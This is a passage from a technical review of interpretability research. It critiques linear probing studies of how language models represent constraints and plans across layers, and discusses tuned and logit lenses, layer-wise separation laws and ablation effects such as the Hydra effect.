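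Rocchetti and Ferrara call these dependencies causal, but the operation only changes the vectors that go into a probe. The model never continues from the edited activations, so the experiment can't show whether the model's output would have changed. The algorithm itself could also cause some of the asymmetry. It keeps removing directions until accuracy on the source task falls below 0.55, so erasing a task that takes many rounds removes more of the space and lowers the accuracy of other probes more. Removing an equal number of random directions would show how much of the drop comes from the number of directions removed.

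In Llama, open-ended text such as a continuation of "What a beautiful" mostly activated the probes' directions weakly, except those for topic and toxicity. In Qwen, it often activated them more strongly than the constrained tasks did, which suggests that Qwen's probes relied on general features of language. The open-ended text lacked the chat template, though, which may explain part of the difference between open-ended text and constrained tasks in Llama.

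The transfer results reasonably support the case against one universal signal. But this conclusion is about what linear probes share across these datasets, and the network may still use a shared mechanism when generating text.

### Why would exclusion appear before inclusion?

Whether a response includes "house" and whether it avoids "house" depend on the same fact, so a network that can detect one should also detect the other. Yet exclusion passed 0.9 in the first layers, while inclusion peaked late. In Rocchetti and Ferrara's illustration, the two tasks use the same two sentences with the labels reversed. If the full datasets were built this way, the two curves should be very similar.

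The paper's appendix offers a likely explanation. Both tasks use the same sixteen words, among them "dog", "recipe", "smoker", "the", "and" and "is". Swapping responses between instructions works well for creating non-compliant inclusion examples, since a sentence written to contain "dog" rarely contains "recipe". It rarely works for exclusion, because a sentence written to avoid "dog" almost always avoids "recipe" too. The non-compliant exclusion examples must therefore either involve very common words or come from another source.

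The failures probably did not come from swapping followed by a check that the forbidden word occurs. If they had, nearly all of them would belong to prompts that forbid "the", "and" or "is". A probe could then ignore the response, labelling every example with one of those prompts a failure and every other example a success. If the compliant examples are spread evenly over the sixteen words, this rule would get all the failures and thirteen-sixteenths of the successes right, or about 91 per cent overall. It would work just as well at the connectors, so the mean for exclusion would be far above 0.83.

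More likely, the failures are sentences chosen because they contain the forbidden word. A probe could then ignore the prompt and detect any of the thirteen less common words. A sentence containing "smoker" is nearly always a failure, because compliant sentences seldom contain any of the thirteen. If the probe does no better than chance when the forbidden word is "the", "and" or "is", it is right about 91 per cent of the time (13/16 × 1 + 3/16 × 0.5). This shortcut doesn't work for inclusion, where compliant and swapped sentences all contain a listed word and only a comparison with the prompt can separate them. In BERT, the words in a sentence were among the earliest things to become readable, so a probe that needs only this information should do well in early layers.

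A difference in origin could have a similar effect, for example if one set of sentences was written by a model and the other came from the web. It might also explain why Llama's topic probe did so well on exclusion. A probe that had learned whether a text matches the subject of its prompt should give reversed answers on exclusion, where the matching sentence is the wrong one.

One could test this by running the exclusion responses through the model without their prompts. If the probes still scored around 0.9, they would not be detecting compliance. Without that test, the early result for exclusion is poor evidence about where networks represent forbidden words. The pattern may also be quite different when a model is about to write a forbidden word. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that the word then emerges only in layers 22 to 27.

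### Before the answer begins

Rocchetti and Ferrara also plotted accuracy against progress through the response. Accuracy was near 0.5 at the connectors, rose sharply once the response began, remained between 0.85 and 0.95 through the body, and peaked at the end-of-sequence token. They conclude that networks monitor constraints while generating and plan little beforehand.

The design can't support the claim about planning. A token's activations depend only on the tokens up to and including it, so activations at the connectors are the same whichever response follows. The dataset pairs prompts with both compliant and non-compliant responses. If the two are equally common for each prompt, the best possible probe scores exactly 0.5 at the connectors, even if the network has planned its whole answer. The responses were also ready-made, so the labels don't show whether the probed model's own response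 would have complied.

"Monitoring" also overstates what the high accuracy in the body shows. A fifth of the way into a sentence, the required word usually hasn't appeared, so there is nothing to check yet. The probe may be detecting that the sentence is about cooking when the required word is "recipe". Word inclusion would then resemble topic, which fits with both peaking late. The researchers' software can record a *completion index*, the token at which a response fulfils its instruction. Plotting accuracy around that token would separate the two explanations, because a real check for the word should succeed only from there on.

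To look for planning, one has to label the answers that a model gives itself. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, did this for six properties:

- the number of tokens in the answer
- the number of reasoning steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which of four animals enters a story
- which of five options the model picks after explaining itself
- whether its answer to a hard multiple-choice question is correct
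- whether its verdict on a factual statement is correct

The study used four chat models and the four base models behind them, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every model produced its most likely token at each step, so it always gave the same answer to a given prompt. Small nonlinear probes then predicted the property from the model's activations. The probes beat the baselines on all six properties, and still did so on a second dataset for the same task. The chat models gave better results than the base models, especially for length and reasoning steps.

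Dong and colleagues enlarged their data by cutting answers off several tokens before the revealing word and taking the activations at the cut. Some of these examples are easier because the partial answer gives hints. If a story has reached "a wise old", for instance, "owl" is a reasonable guess from the text alone. They kept each cut answer in the same split as its original, which prevents leakage between training and testing but leaves these easier cases in the test set. The scores therefore overstate what a probe can predict from a prompt alone.

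The same augmentation makes their finding about timing harder to interpret. Probe accuracy for the animal and for answer correctness was high at the start of the answer, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this as a global plan, then local word-by-word writing, then renewed clarity. But they trained the probes mostly on activations from the start of answers and from just before the revealing word, so the probes may have been less accurate at positions with fewer training examples. The high accuracy at the start, which is the part that conflicts with Rocchetti and Ferrara, is harder to dismiss.

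Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, tested whether a model's internal state before it answers predicts whether the answer will follow the instruction. They used simple, checkable instructions based on IFEval and found a direction in that state that they call the *instruction-following dimension*. They scored their probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, for which guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored 0.77, 0.83, 0.74 and 0.88 on four models when the tasks were new but the types of instruction were familiar, and close to chance when the type of instruction was new.

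| | Rocchetti and Ferrara | Dong and colleagues | Heo and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the answers | four models and existing texts | the probed model | the probed model |
| Label | the text satisfies the prompt | a property of the answer | the answer follows the instruction |
| Can the prompt predict the label? | no, by design | yes, partly | yes, partly |
| Result before the answer | about 0.5 | above baseline | 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks |

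The results in the last row are compatible because probes run before the answer succeed when the prompt can predict the label and fail when it can't. Researchers still dispute whether that success shows a plan or only a good reading of the prompt.

### How much the prompt gives away

Heo and colleagues' success rates for each type of instruction allow a rough check of whether the probes could have scored as well by recognising only the type. If a model follows one type 90 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent of the time, with equally many prompts of each, ranking every prompt of the easy type above every prompt of the hard type gives an AUROC of 0.81, with no information about any particular answer. The same calculation on the published success rates gives about 0.81, 0.85, 0.79 and between 0.88 and 0.91 for the four models. These figures match or exceed the probes' scores on all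 four, though the comparison assumes that the reported scores pool all the types. A probe that had mostly learned to recognise the type of instruction would also fail on new types, as these did.

The direction is still relevant to the model's behaviour, since Heo and colleagues found that moving the representations along it raised success rates more than random changes did. They also found that it is related more to how a prompt is phrased than to how difficult the task is, which again makes it largely a property of the prompt.

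*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) tested length more carefully, training linear probes on the last token of the prompt to predict how many tokens the answer would have. With Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems, always guessing the median length was off by 58.7 tokens on average. A regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary was off by 50.5, and the probe by 42.3. The regression therefore achieved half of the probe's improvement over the median guess without using a neural network.

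They also drew ten answers to each prompt, whose lengths differed from one another by 34.8 tokens on average. This is the lowest error possible for a predictor that sees only the prompt, because the remaining variation comes from the random choice of tokens. The probe closed 69 per cent of the gap between the error from guessing the median length and this minimum. When the prompt fixed the length by asking the model to count down from a given number, the probe's error was about 5 tokens, against 150 for the median guess.

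The length estimate improves as the answer proceeds. Merzouk and colleagues compared a probe that uses every position with a simple countdown from the initial estimate. The probe was better by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. On the maths problems, its error was 36.6 tokens, against 44.0 for the countdown. For length, then, there is some planning before the answer as well as some monitoring and revision during it.

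*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that activations at the last token of the prompt already carry information about whether a model's first attempt at a programming task will pass its tests. Across 444 tasks, prompt length alone also predicted this better than chance, so the study also trains probes on activations after removing whatever a linear regression on prompt length can explain. This controls only for prompt length, so a probe that could tell hard problems from easy ones would do well even if the model had planned none of the code.

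Language models don't generally seem to represent upcoming text far in advance. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used linear probes to predict later tokens in general text. For the token eight places ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline based only on word frequency, at any layer of three models. Response length and a story's animal may be unusual in being predictable so far in advance.

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model represents what it will exclude before it starts to answer. Agarwal fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar, then probed the last token of the prompt for which of the five the recipe would omit. A baseline that always predicted each ingredient's usual status, included or omitted, was right 77.4 per cent of the time.

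| Layer | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| 16 | 79.4% | 82.6% |
| 24 | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| 32 (last) | 68.4% | 78.4% |

The best probe gained 6.4 points, all from soy sauce and sugar. Agarwal points out that a recipe may lack soy sauce because of the ban or because the dish never called for it, so the probe could be detecting the cuisine. The labels make the cuisine explanation more plausible. Garlic was missing from only 19 per cent of the recipes used for this test, so whichever model wrote them was not following the ban on garlic. The successfully trained models, by contrast, left out all five ingredients for about 90 per cent of dishes.

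A better experiment would use the conditional probing described earlier, with the type of instruction and the wording of the prompt as the baseline. Any information a layer provided beyond that baseline would be a stronger candidate for a plan, but only an intervention could show that the model uses it.

### The same property at two depths

If recognising a property and anticipating it are different tasks, their depth profiles should differ. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to obey length limits, shows this for length in Qwen2.5-7B. Its probes predicted a response's final length from each layer, at the last generated token and at the first. At the last token, where the text is complete, length was readable from layer 2. At the first token, the probes found almost no information about length in the shallow layers but improved sharply around layer 10 of 28.

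They describe the later signal as planning. If the prompts stated a target length, as the ones they used for training did, the signal could also be the requested number being carried from the prompt to the position where the answer starts. Either way, length would appear near the bottom of this network in a study of finished text, and well above that in a study of upcoming text.

Dong and colleagues found a comparable pattern when probing before the model answered. Their probes for length and reasoning steps were weak in early layers, best in the middle and somewhat worse near the end. Probes for the story's animal and the chosen option did best in late layers, while those for correctness did about equally well in all but the first few layers. Length is thus an early-layer property in Rocchetti and Ferrara's experiment and a middle-layer one here. The difference probably depends less on the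 models than on whether the probe is applied before or after the text is written.

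## What a gradual rise across layers can mean

Many of the depth profiles described so far rise gradually. In BERT, for instance, the probes for two semantic tasks improved across nearly all the layers. It is tempting to infer that the network spreads the work over those layers too. But at least four kinds of network would produce a smooth curve for formality:

- Every layer adds a little evidence, so the signal for "formal" grows steadily.
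- A single layer settles each note, but it is a different layer for different notes. "Dear Sir" might settle one note at layer 2, while another depends on its sentence structure and has to wait until layer 6.
- One layer writes the signal, and later layers make it easier to read by removing whatever interferes with it.
- The signal is complete at some other token, and attention gradually copies it to the position that the researcher probes.

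Only the first case is clearly distributed. The second is localised for each note but looks distributed because the curve averages over many notes. In the third, every layer raises the curve, but the whole signal depends on one layer.

### Three networks with the same curve

An invented example shows how different these networks can be. Three networks with eight layers each represent whether a note is formal, and half of the notes are. A probe gets the same results on all three:

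| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These are the values of Φ(0.3 × l), where l is the layer number and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x.

In network A, every layer adds 0.3 units of signal, positive for formal notes and negative for informal ones. Each note also has noise, drawn once from a standard normal distribution. The probe checks whether the total is above or below zero, so after layer l it is right with probability Φ(0.3 × l). Removing any one layer leaves seven contributions instead of eight, so the final accuracy is Φ(2.1), or 0.98.

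In network B, each layer completely settles a share of the notes, and the probe guesses on the rest. If the layers so far have settled a share c, accuracy is c + (1 − c)/2, so c = 2 × accuracy − 1. Layer 1 settles 24 per cent of the notes, and all eight layers together settle 98 per cent. Without layer 1, the probe guesses on that layer's notes and gets half of them right. Final accuracy therefore falls from 0.99 to 0.87, losing the 12 points layer 1 had added to the curve. Layer 3 had added 9 points, so removing only layer 3 leaves 0.90.

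In network C, layer 1 writes a signal of plus or minus 1 amid noise with a standard deviation of 3.33. Layer 2 halves the noise by subtracting half of it, layer 3 reduces the remaining noise to two-thirds, layer 4 to three-quarters, and so on. After layer l, the signal is 0.3 × l times the standard deviation of the noise, which gives the same curve. Without layer 1, there is no signal, and accuracy is 0.50. Without layer 3, the final noise is 1.5 times as large, and accuracy is Φ(2.4/1.5), or 0.95.

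| Layer removed | Network A | Network B | Network C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Removing layer 1 easily distinguishes the three networks, but removing layer 2 doesn't distinguish B from C, and removing layer 8, the last layer, doesn't distinguish any of them. Without layer 8, the stream ends as it was after layer 7, so the result only repeats the seventh point on the curve.

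These figures assume that the remaining layers work as before, but real networks often compensate for a missing layer. They also assume that each layer of network C removes a fixed proportion of the noise. If each layer subtracted a fixed amount instead, removing layer 3 would leave 0.85, which is worse than in network B.

Under the fourth explanation, a network can look exactly like network A. Suppose the embedding of the word "formal" in the prompt already carries the whole signal, and attention in each layer copies 0.3 units of it to the last token. Removing a layer then does as much damage as it does in A. Only a probe at the word "formal" would distinguish the two, because its accuracy would be high from the start.

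### Sudden jumps

A sudden jump is no better as evidence that one layer is responsible. Suppose that a prompt requires the word "house", and let the *margin* be the score for "house" minus the score for its strongest rival. The margin starts at −2.25, and each of eight layers adds 0.5. It rises from −0.25 after layer 4 to 0.25 after layer 5, so "house" takes the lead at layer 5, although that layer added no more than any other. Removing either layer 2 or layer 5 would lower the final margin from 1.75 to 1.25.

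The same changes in margin from layer to layer can produce a sharp jump or a gradual rise, depending on how much the prompts differ. If the prompts' margins vary around these values with a standard deviation of 0.1, the share of prompts with "house" in the lead rises from 1 to 99 per cent between layers 4 and 5. With a standard deviation of 1, it rises from 4 per cent after layer 1 to 96 per cent after layer 8.

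### Refinement in residual networks

There are theoretical reasons to expect something like network C. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) tries to explain why residual networks, which add each block's output to a running total, tolerate having layers removed or shuffled. In earlier experiments, removing any layer from a non-residual 15-layer image classifier raised its error to about 90 per cent, which is chance with ten categories. Removing a layer from a residual network usually raised its error only slightly, and the error rose gradually as its layers were shuffled more. These results would be strange if each layer built a new representation out of the previous one.

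Greff and colleagues propose that a group of neighbouring blocks works on a single representation. The first block makes a rough estimate and the others refine it. If a(k) is a feature's value after block k, and A is the value it is heading for, the estimate should be right on average at every block:

mean of (a(k) − A) = 0

Each block's output therefore averages zero over the data, and refinement should shrink the spread of the error from block to block. They checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet, whose blocks form four groups. The mean error was close to zero in the first three groups, and the spread shrank in all four.

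This is weaker support than it seems, because in practice A has to come from the end of the group, and any sequence gets closer to its own endpoint. Even if the blocks only added unrelated random amounts with a mean of zero, the average difference from the endpoint would be zero and the spread of the differences would shrink. The results on removing and shuffling layers are better evidence.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, derive a similar picture from the training objective. Each block changes the stream from h to h + F(h). If the changes are small, the final loss is approximately

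loss at the end ≈ loss if the network stopped at block i + sum over later blocks of F(h) · gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the loss, so it encourages each block's output to point against the gradient. The blocks then resemble successive steps of gradient descent on the activations instead of the weights. In four residual networks trained on small images, the blocks' outputs did point against the gradient on average, most strongly in the higher blocks.

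The early blocks behaved differently. In two of the four networks, the first block's output was up to twice as long as the vector it was added to. Removing that block ruined the network's performance, while removing most of the higher ones made little difference. This resembles network C, where later layers refine what the first layer writes. Removing any single block did not badly hurt the other two networks. They had extra layers that change the size of the representation, and these may have done the early blocks' job.

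Jastrzębski and colleagues also attached the classifier after each block in the last part of the network and found that accuracy rose very gradually. They then selected *borderline* examples, for which a change of less than 10 per cent in probability would flip the answer between right and wrong. The next block corrected many of these, while accuracy over the whole dataset hardly changed. So the gradual rise came partly from small changes in probability that turned individual wrong answers into right ones.

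### Do all layers contribute equally?

Some researchers have gone further and proposed that every layer contributes the same amount. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured how well image classifiers separate their categories at each layer. Their measure compares the spread of examples within a category, SSw, with the spread of the category averages, SSb:

D = Tr(SSw × SSb⁺)

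Here Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix, and SSb⁺ is a generalised inverse of SSb. A large D means that the categories overlap. In trained networks, D fell by roughly the same factor at each layer:

D(l) ≈ ρ^l × D(0)

In a 20-layer network trained on pictures of clothing, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers. The law began to emerge in this network only after 100 passes through the training data. In an untrained network, D could rise with depth, and early in training the lower layers improved faster than the upper ones.

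When each layer removes the same proportion of the remaining D, later layers remove smaller amounts. With ρ at 0.818, the first layer removes 18 per cent of the original D and the tenth only 3 per cent. Network A, where every layer adds the same signal, doesn't follow the law. Its D falls by 75 per cent between layers 1 and 2, but by 23 per cent between layers 7 and 8. Network C has the same values of D as network A, so we can't tell from D that one of them depends completely on its first layer.

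He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, extended the idea to language models. They numbered the tokens in the vocabulary and used linear regression to predict the next token's number, x, from the activations at each layer. The *prediction residual* is the share of the variance that the regression fails to explain:

PR = sum of (x − predicted x)² / sum of (x − average x)²

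PR(l) ≈ ρ^(l−1) × PR(1)

The correlation between layer number and the logarithm of PR was between −0.983 and −0.997 in a wide range of models, including Llama 3. He and Su conclude that each layer contributes equally, and that this counts against the idea that certain layers contribute most.

I doubt the law can support this. A token's number in the vocabulary is close to arbitrary, except that many vocabularies give common tokens lower numbers, so the regression may largely be predicting how common the next token is. The improvement is also tiny in GPT-1, the one model with a reported figure, where ρ is about 0.993 and the unexplained share falls by only about 7 per cent over twelve layers. Over that range, a fall by equal proportions at each layer would differ from a fall by equal amounts by less than a thousandth of the starting value at any layer, so a high correlation can't distinguish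 them. The law also describes average readability, which was identical in the three invented networks.

The law didn't hold for T5, which processes its input with one stack of layers and generates its output with another. It was also noisy for BERT, even when the regression predicted masked words, as BERT was trained to do.

The earlier law has been tested more thoroughly. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves a special case, in which a closely related measure falls at least geometrically across the layers of certain networks without nonlinear steps. But Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, report that just as many networks break the law as follow it. They trained small classifiers on handwritten digits, varying the nonlinearity of the layers and the randomness of training,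 which they controlled through the learning rate, the batch size, dropout, or errors added to the data. Strong nonlinearity with little randomness shifted the work to the deep layers, while weak nonlinearity with a lot of randomness shifted it to the shallow ones. The networks that split the work evenly lay between these extremes and were also the most accurate on new data.

Shi and colleagues explain this with a mechanical analogy. A row of blocks, joined by springs, sits on a rough floor while someone pulls the last block. Friction absorbs some of the pull at each block, so the springs furthest from the hand stretch least. In the simplest version, each spring stretches further than the one behind it by the friction divided by the spring's stiffness. Shaking the row evens out the stretching and can reverse the imbalance. Friction stands for nonlinearity, shaking for randomness and stretching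 for the separation that a layer achieves. Their results show that an even split of this separation across layers depends on training choices and doesn't follow from having many layers. They worked with small image classifiers, so the results don't show how evenly a language model would split it.

The layers of large language models are unequal by some measures. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared the length of each layer's output with the length of the residual stream it is added to, using Llama 3.1 70B and ten maths problems. The ratio was steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The direction of the outputs changed at about the same place. Earlier outputs tended to point against what was already in the stream, which suggests erasing, and later ones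 tended to strengthen it.

This doesn't strictly contradict the law for language models, because a short vector in the right direction can help prediction as much as a long one. But it rules out "every layer contributes equally" as a general description. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the prediction of the current token.

They also trained linear maps from the layers of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seems to do the same things in smaller steps. If so, a curve could look smoother in a deeper network because it has more points.

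### Reading the prediction at each layer

So far, refinement has been something inferred from distances and error rates. One can also watch the prediction itself. The *logit lens* takes the stream after a middle layer and passes it straight to the network's own output matrix, as if all the remaining layers had written nothing:

scores = W × norm(h(l))

W is that output matrix, and norm is the final layer normalisation. The lens needs no training, so it can't learn the task itself, as a probe can. But it assumes that middle layers already use the same directions as the last layer.

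*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in the BLOOM and OPT model families, the logit lens's top guess at more than half the layers was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens favoured some tokens so consistently that its average predictions were 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own at most layers. By the same measure, the average predictions of two models from one family, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

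Their *tuned lens* adds a correction for each layer:

scores = W × norm(A(l)h(l) + b(l))

The matrix A(l) and the vector b(l) translate layer l's directions into those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues train them to reproduce the model's final prediction, whether or not it is correct, so the lens is less likely to learn information that the model lacks. The resulting predictions tend to converge smoothly, and each layer's are better than the previous layer's. To check that the lens doesn't rely on something irrelevant to the model, they identified the directions that influenced the lens most and removed them from the model's activations. This tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too.

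The same network can show a gradual rise through a trained lens and a sudden one through the logit lens. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) applied both lenses to eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. With the trained lens, the model's final choice was already the top candidate at layer 1 for between a fifth and a third of positions, and this share rose steadily with depth. With the logit lens, the share was about 1 per cent in the early layers and 3 to 10 per cent through the middle of the network, and it reached 30 to 50 per cent only in the final layers.

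The trained lens shows that information about the next token is available early. The logit lens shows that this information isn't in a form the output matrix can use until much later. An ordinary probe also adapts to each layer, so like the trained lens, it would miss this late change. Similarly, when a forbidden word emerges late under the logit lens, the lens itself may account for some of the delay.

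### Beyond averaged accuracy

Following individual examples can show whether an average combines many separate steps. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) did this with the tuned lens in four models, recording the first layer at which the model's final token became the top candidate. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, this layer was around 5 on average for determiners such as "the" and close to 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For three-token answers like "New York City", the first, second and third tokens became the top candidate in Pythia at around layers 27, 20 and 12. The first token was the hardest to predict, and the others were easier once the model had written it.

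A depth profile that mixes these tokens would rise gradually, and its shape would depend on the mixture. If formal notes contain more long nouns than informal ones, the model's predictions for formal notes could settle in later layers for that reason alone.

Some tokens probably reach first place early by luck. At layer 1 of Pythia, more than 75 per cent of the top candidates were among the ten most common tokens in the language, whatever the text, and the model later replaced about 80 per cent of those guesses. When the right answer was "the", the default guess happened to be correct. Gupta and colleagues therefore also recorded the last layer at which each token moved into first place, and function words again did so earliest. They also trained a version of the lens that learned far less from the most common token. That token still dominated the early layers, so the default guesses don't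 seem to come from the lens.

Even so, steps at different layers don't prove that each example has its own decisive layer. In network A, a formal note whose noise is −1 has a total of −0.1 after layer 3 and 0.2 after layer 4, so the probe gets it wrong through layer 3 and right from layer 4 on. In networks A and C, every note that starts out wrong flips at most once, at a layer that depends on its noise. If the unsettled notes in network B keep their initial guess until a layer settles them, the number of notes that flip at each layer is the same in all three networks.

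A continuous measure avoids this problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, used one on a different axis, training time. Averaged over a large body of text, a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as training proceeds. For individual tokens, the loss (a measure of how little probability the model gave the right token) stays level, drops over a short interval and levels off again. Wang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each token:

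loss ≈ level after + drop × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

σ is the S-shaped logistic function, τ is when the drop happens, and λ is how abrupt it is. From the distribution of the values of τ and one typical drop, they could reconstruct the slope of the average curve. The same token also dropped at about the same time in separate training runs, so the steps weren't just noise.

The same arithmetic would work with layers in place of training steps, though the result for training steps isn't evidence about layers. One would fit such a curve across layers to each note's margin, here the probe's score in favour of the correct label. In network B, the margin stays flat, then jumps at one layer. In network A, it grows by 0.3 at every layer for every note, so the fit would find no abrupt step.

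Margins are less helpful for separating A from C, because many researchers rescale each layer's activations to a standard spread before training probes. A's values are C's multiplied by 0.3 × l, so after rescaling the two networks have identical margins for every note at every layer. Telling them apart then requires an intervention, such as removing layer 1. Without rescaling, the margins can differ. For a note whose noise favours the correct label, the margin in A might rise from 1.3 to 3.4 across the eight layers, while the margin in C falls from 4.3 to 1.4 as the layers remove the helpful noise.

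Another approach is to select the most important layer separately for each token, as *ScopeSAE* (2026) does. It scores each layer by multiplying the layer's activations by the gradient of the next token's log-probability and summing the results, which estimates how much the prediction depends on that layer. Some layer will always score highest, even if others score almost as high, so the size of its lead matters more than which layer it is.

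*Change-point* methods, which are meant to find the layer where a curve changes shape, have a similar weakness. One common version picks the point furthest from a straight line between the curve's ends. On the probe curve of the three invented networks, it picks layer 4, although nothing special happens there in any of them. Lombardo and colleagues used such a method to divide their models into three phases. They tracked which directions the trained lens relied on and how similar these were in neighbouring layers. The similarity rose, levelled off and fell, and the method placed the boundaries at about 20 and 79 per cent of the network's depth on average.

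Lombardo and colleagues' method looks for exactly one boundary in each half of the network, so the method itself fixes the number of boundaries at two. Their positions are more informative, because they moved little when the researchers changed how many directions to include, and they varied in a regular way with model size. In the Qwen models, the first and last phases took up a nearly fixed number of layers, while the middle phase gained about nine of every ten extra layers. This fits poorly with the linear maps of Csordás and colleagues, which matched layers by relative depth. But the share of positions where the trained lens ranked the correct token first rose smoothly through all three phases, and Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation of the phases rests on correlations.

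A change point is stronger evidence when it comes from an intervention. For example, Gupta and colleagues copied activations from a sentiment task into a multiple-choice question and found a layer beyond which the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead of A, B, C or D. Here too, a steadily growing signal could cause the switch when it outweighs the competing one, so the margin between the two kinds of answer would be more informative than the answer itself.

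## Removing layers, components or information

Probing produced identical curves for the three invented networks, but removing layer 1 easily distinguished them. Removing a part tests whether the network needs it. If a network writes formal notes just as well without layer 14, it doesn't need layer 14 to write them. The test is easy to run but harder to interpret, because the result depends on what replaces the missing part, how one measures the loss, and how the remaining layers respond.

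### What replaces the missing part

A researcher can ablate a whole layer, its attention or MLP block, a single attention head or a single neuron. Training has fitted the later layers to streams that include the output of all of these. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe four possible replacements:

- *Zero ablation* adds nothing. For a whole layer, this means skipping it.
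- *Mean ablation* adds the component's average output over many prompts.
- *Noise ablation* adds the output the component gives when the input contains random noise.
- *Resample ablation* adds the component's output on a different prompt. The researcher repeats this with several prompts and averages the effects.

Suppose one number in a head's output is 7 when the prompt asks for formal text and 3 when it asks for informal text. The head adds at least 3 in either case, and later layers may depend on that for reasons unrelated to tone. Zero ablation removes this shared 3 as well as the difference. Mean ablation replaces the number with 5, which removes only the difference, but no prompt produces a 5, and a nonlinear layer may respond to it strangely. Resample ablation uses a 7 or a 3, which both occur naturally.

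McGrath and colleagues consider resampling the most principled choice for this reason, though they found it noisy and averaged over 15 replacement prompts. The choice of prompts also matters. If half of them ask for formal text, half of the replacements change nothing, and the measured effect is about half as large as it should be. If they all ask for informal text, the replacements push the model towards informality instead of just removing the head's contribution, which makes the test more like activation patching.

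### Measuring the loss

For a constraint, the natural measure is the fall in compliance:

effect = share of outputs that comply before ablation − share that comply after

This isn't enough by itself, because an ablation can damage the model so badly that it writes gibberish. The output then won't be formal or contain "house", even if the removed component had nothing to do with either demand. Compliance with a ban on "house" would rise, because gibberish rarely contains any particular word.

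An ablation experiment needs a control for general damage to the model. Researchers can measure how well the ablated model predicts ordinary text, rate the fluency of its answers, and check its compliance with unrelated constraints. If removing layer 14 lowers compliance with a request for formality from 90 to 55 per cent, while compliance with a word limit falls only from 88 to 85 per cent and fluency is unchanged, layer 14 probably does something specific to tone. If removing layer 1 brings every score close to zero, we learn only that the model can't write without layer 1. Another control is to remove random components of the same size.

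A network can also still comply with a constraint after a removal has partly weakened its ability to do so, so it helps to record the margin by which it complies. The experiments below on language models mostly measure the score or accuracy of a single predicted word. They show how networks respond to removal, but applying their results to constraints on a whole text requires a further inference.

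### Two routes to the same word

A small effect doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant. Imagine a network in which layers 10 and 20 can each write a signal for "house", and one signal is enough to make the model use the word:

| Removed | Signals left | Answers containing "house" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2 | 100% |
| Layer 10 | 1 | 100% |
| Layer 20 | 1 | 100% |
| Layers 10 and 20 | 0 | 0% |

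If either of two layers can handle the word on its own, removing one layer at a time would show no effect for any layer. That result would not mean that no layer handles the word, or that the work is spread thinly over all of them. Removing layers in pairs would identify the two layers, but a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. Some behaviours may have more than two layers that can each do the work, and the same model has 4,960 groups of three.

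The same table could also describe a network where layer 20 is only a backup. It writes nothing as long as layer 10's signal is present, and takes over if the signal is missing. Ablation affects the answers of both networks in the same way, so to tell them apart, one has to compare what layer 20 writes before and after layer 10 is removed.

### How networks compensate

McGrath and colleagues made this comparison in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a given player plays. For each layer, they measured the *direct effect*, which is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's most likely next token. They also measured the *total effect*, which is how much that score falls when they ablate the layer and recompute everything after it.

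For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation should also disrupt the later layers that use the missing output. When they ablated the attention block in layer 18, for example, the attention block in layer 20 contributed more. They call this the *Hydra effect*, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

Some of the compensation came from MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the preferred token. When an attention block that had raised the score was removed, these blocks lowered it less. The two kinds of compensation together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score at middle layers. At layer 23, the layer's direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance in how much the later layers compensated. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so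 dropout can't explain the compensation.

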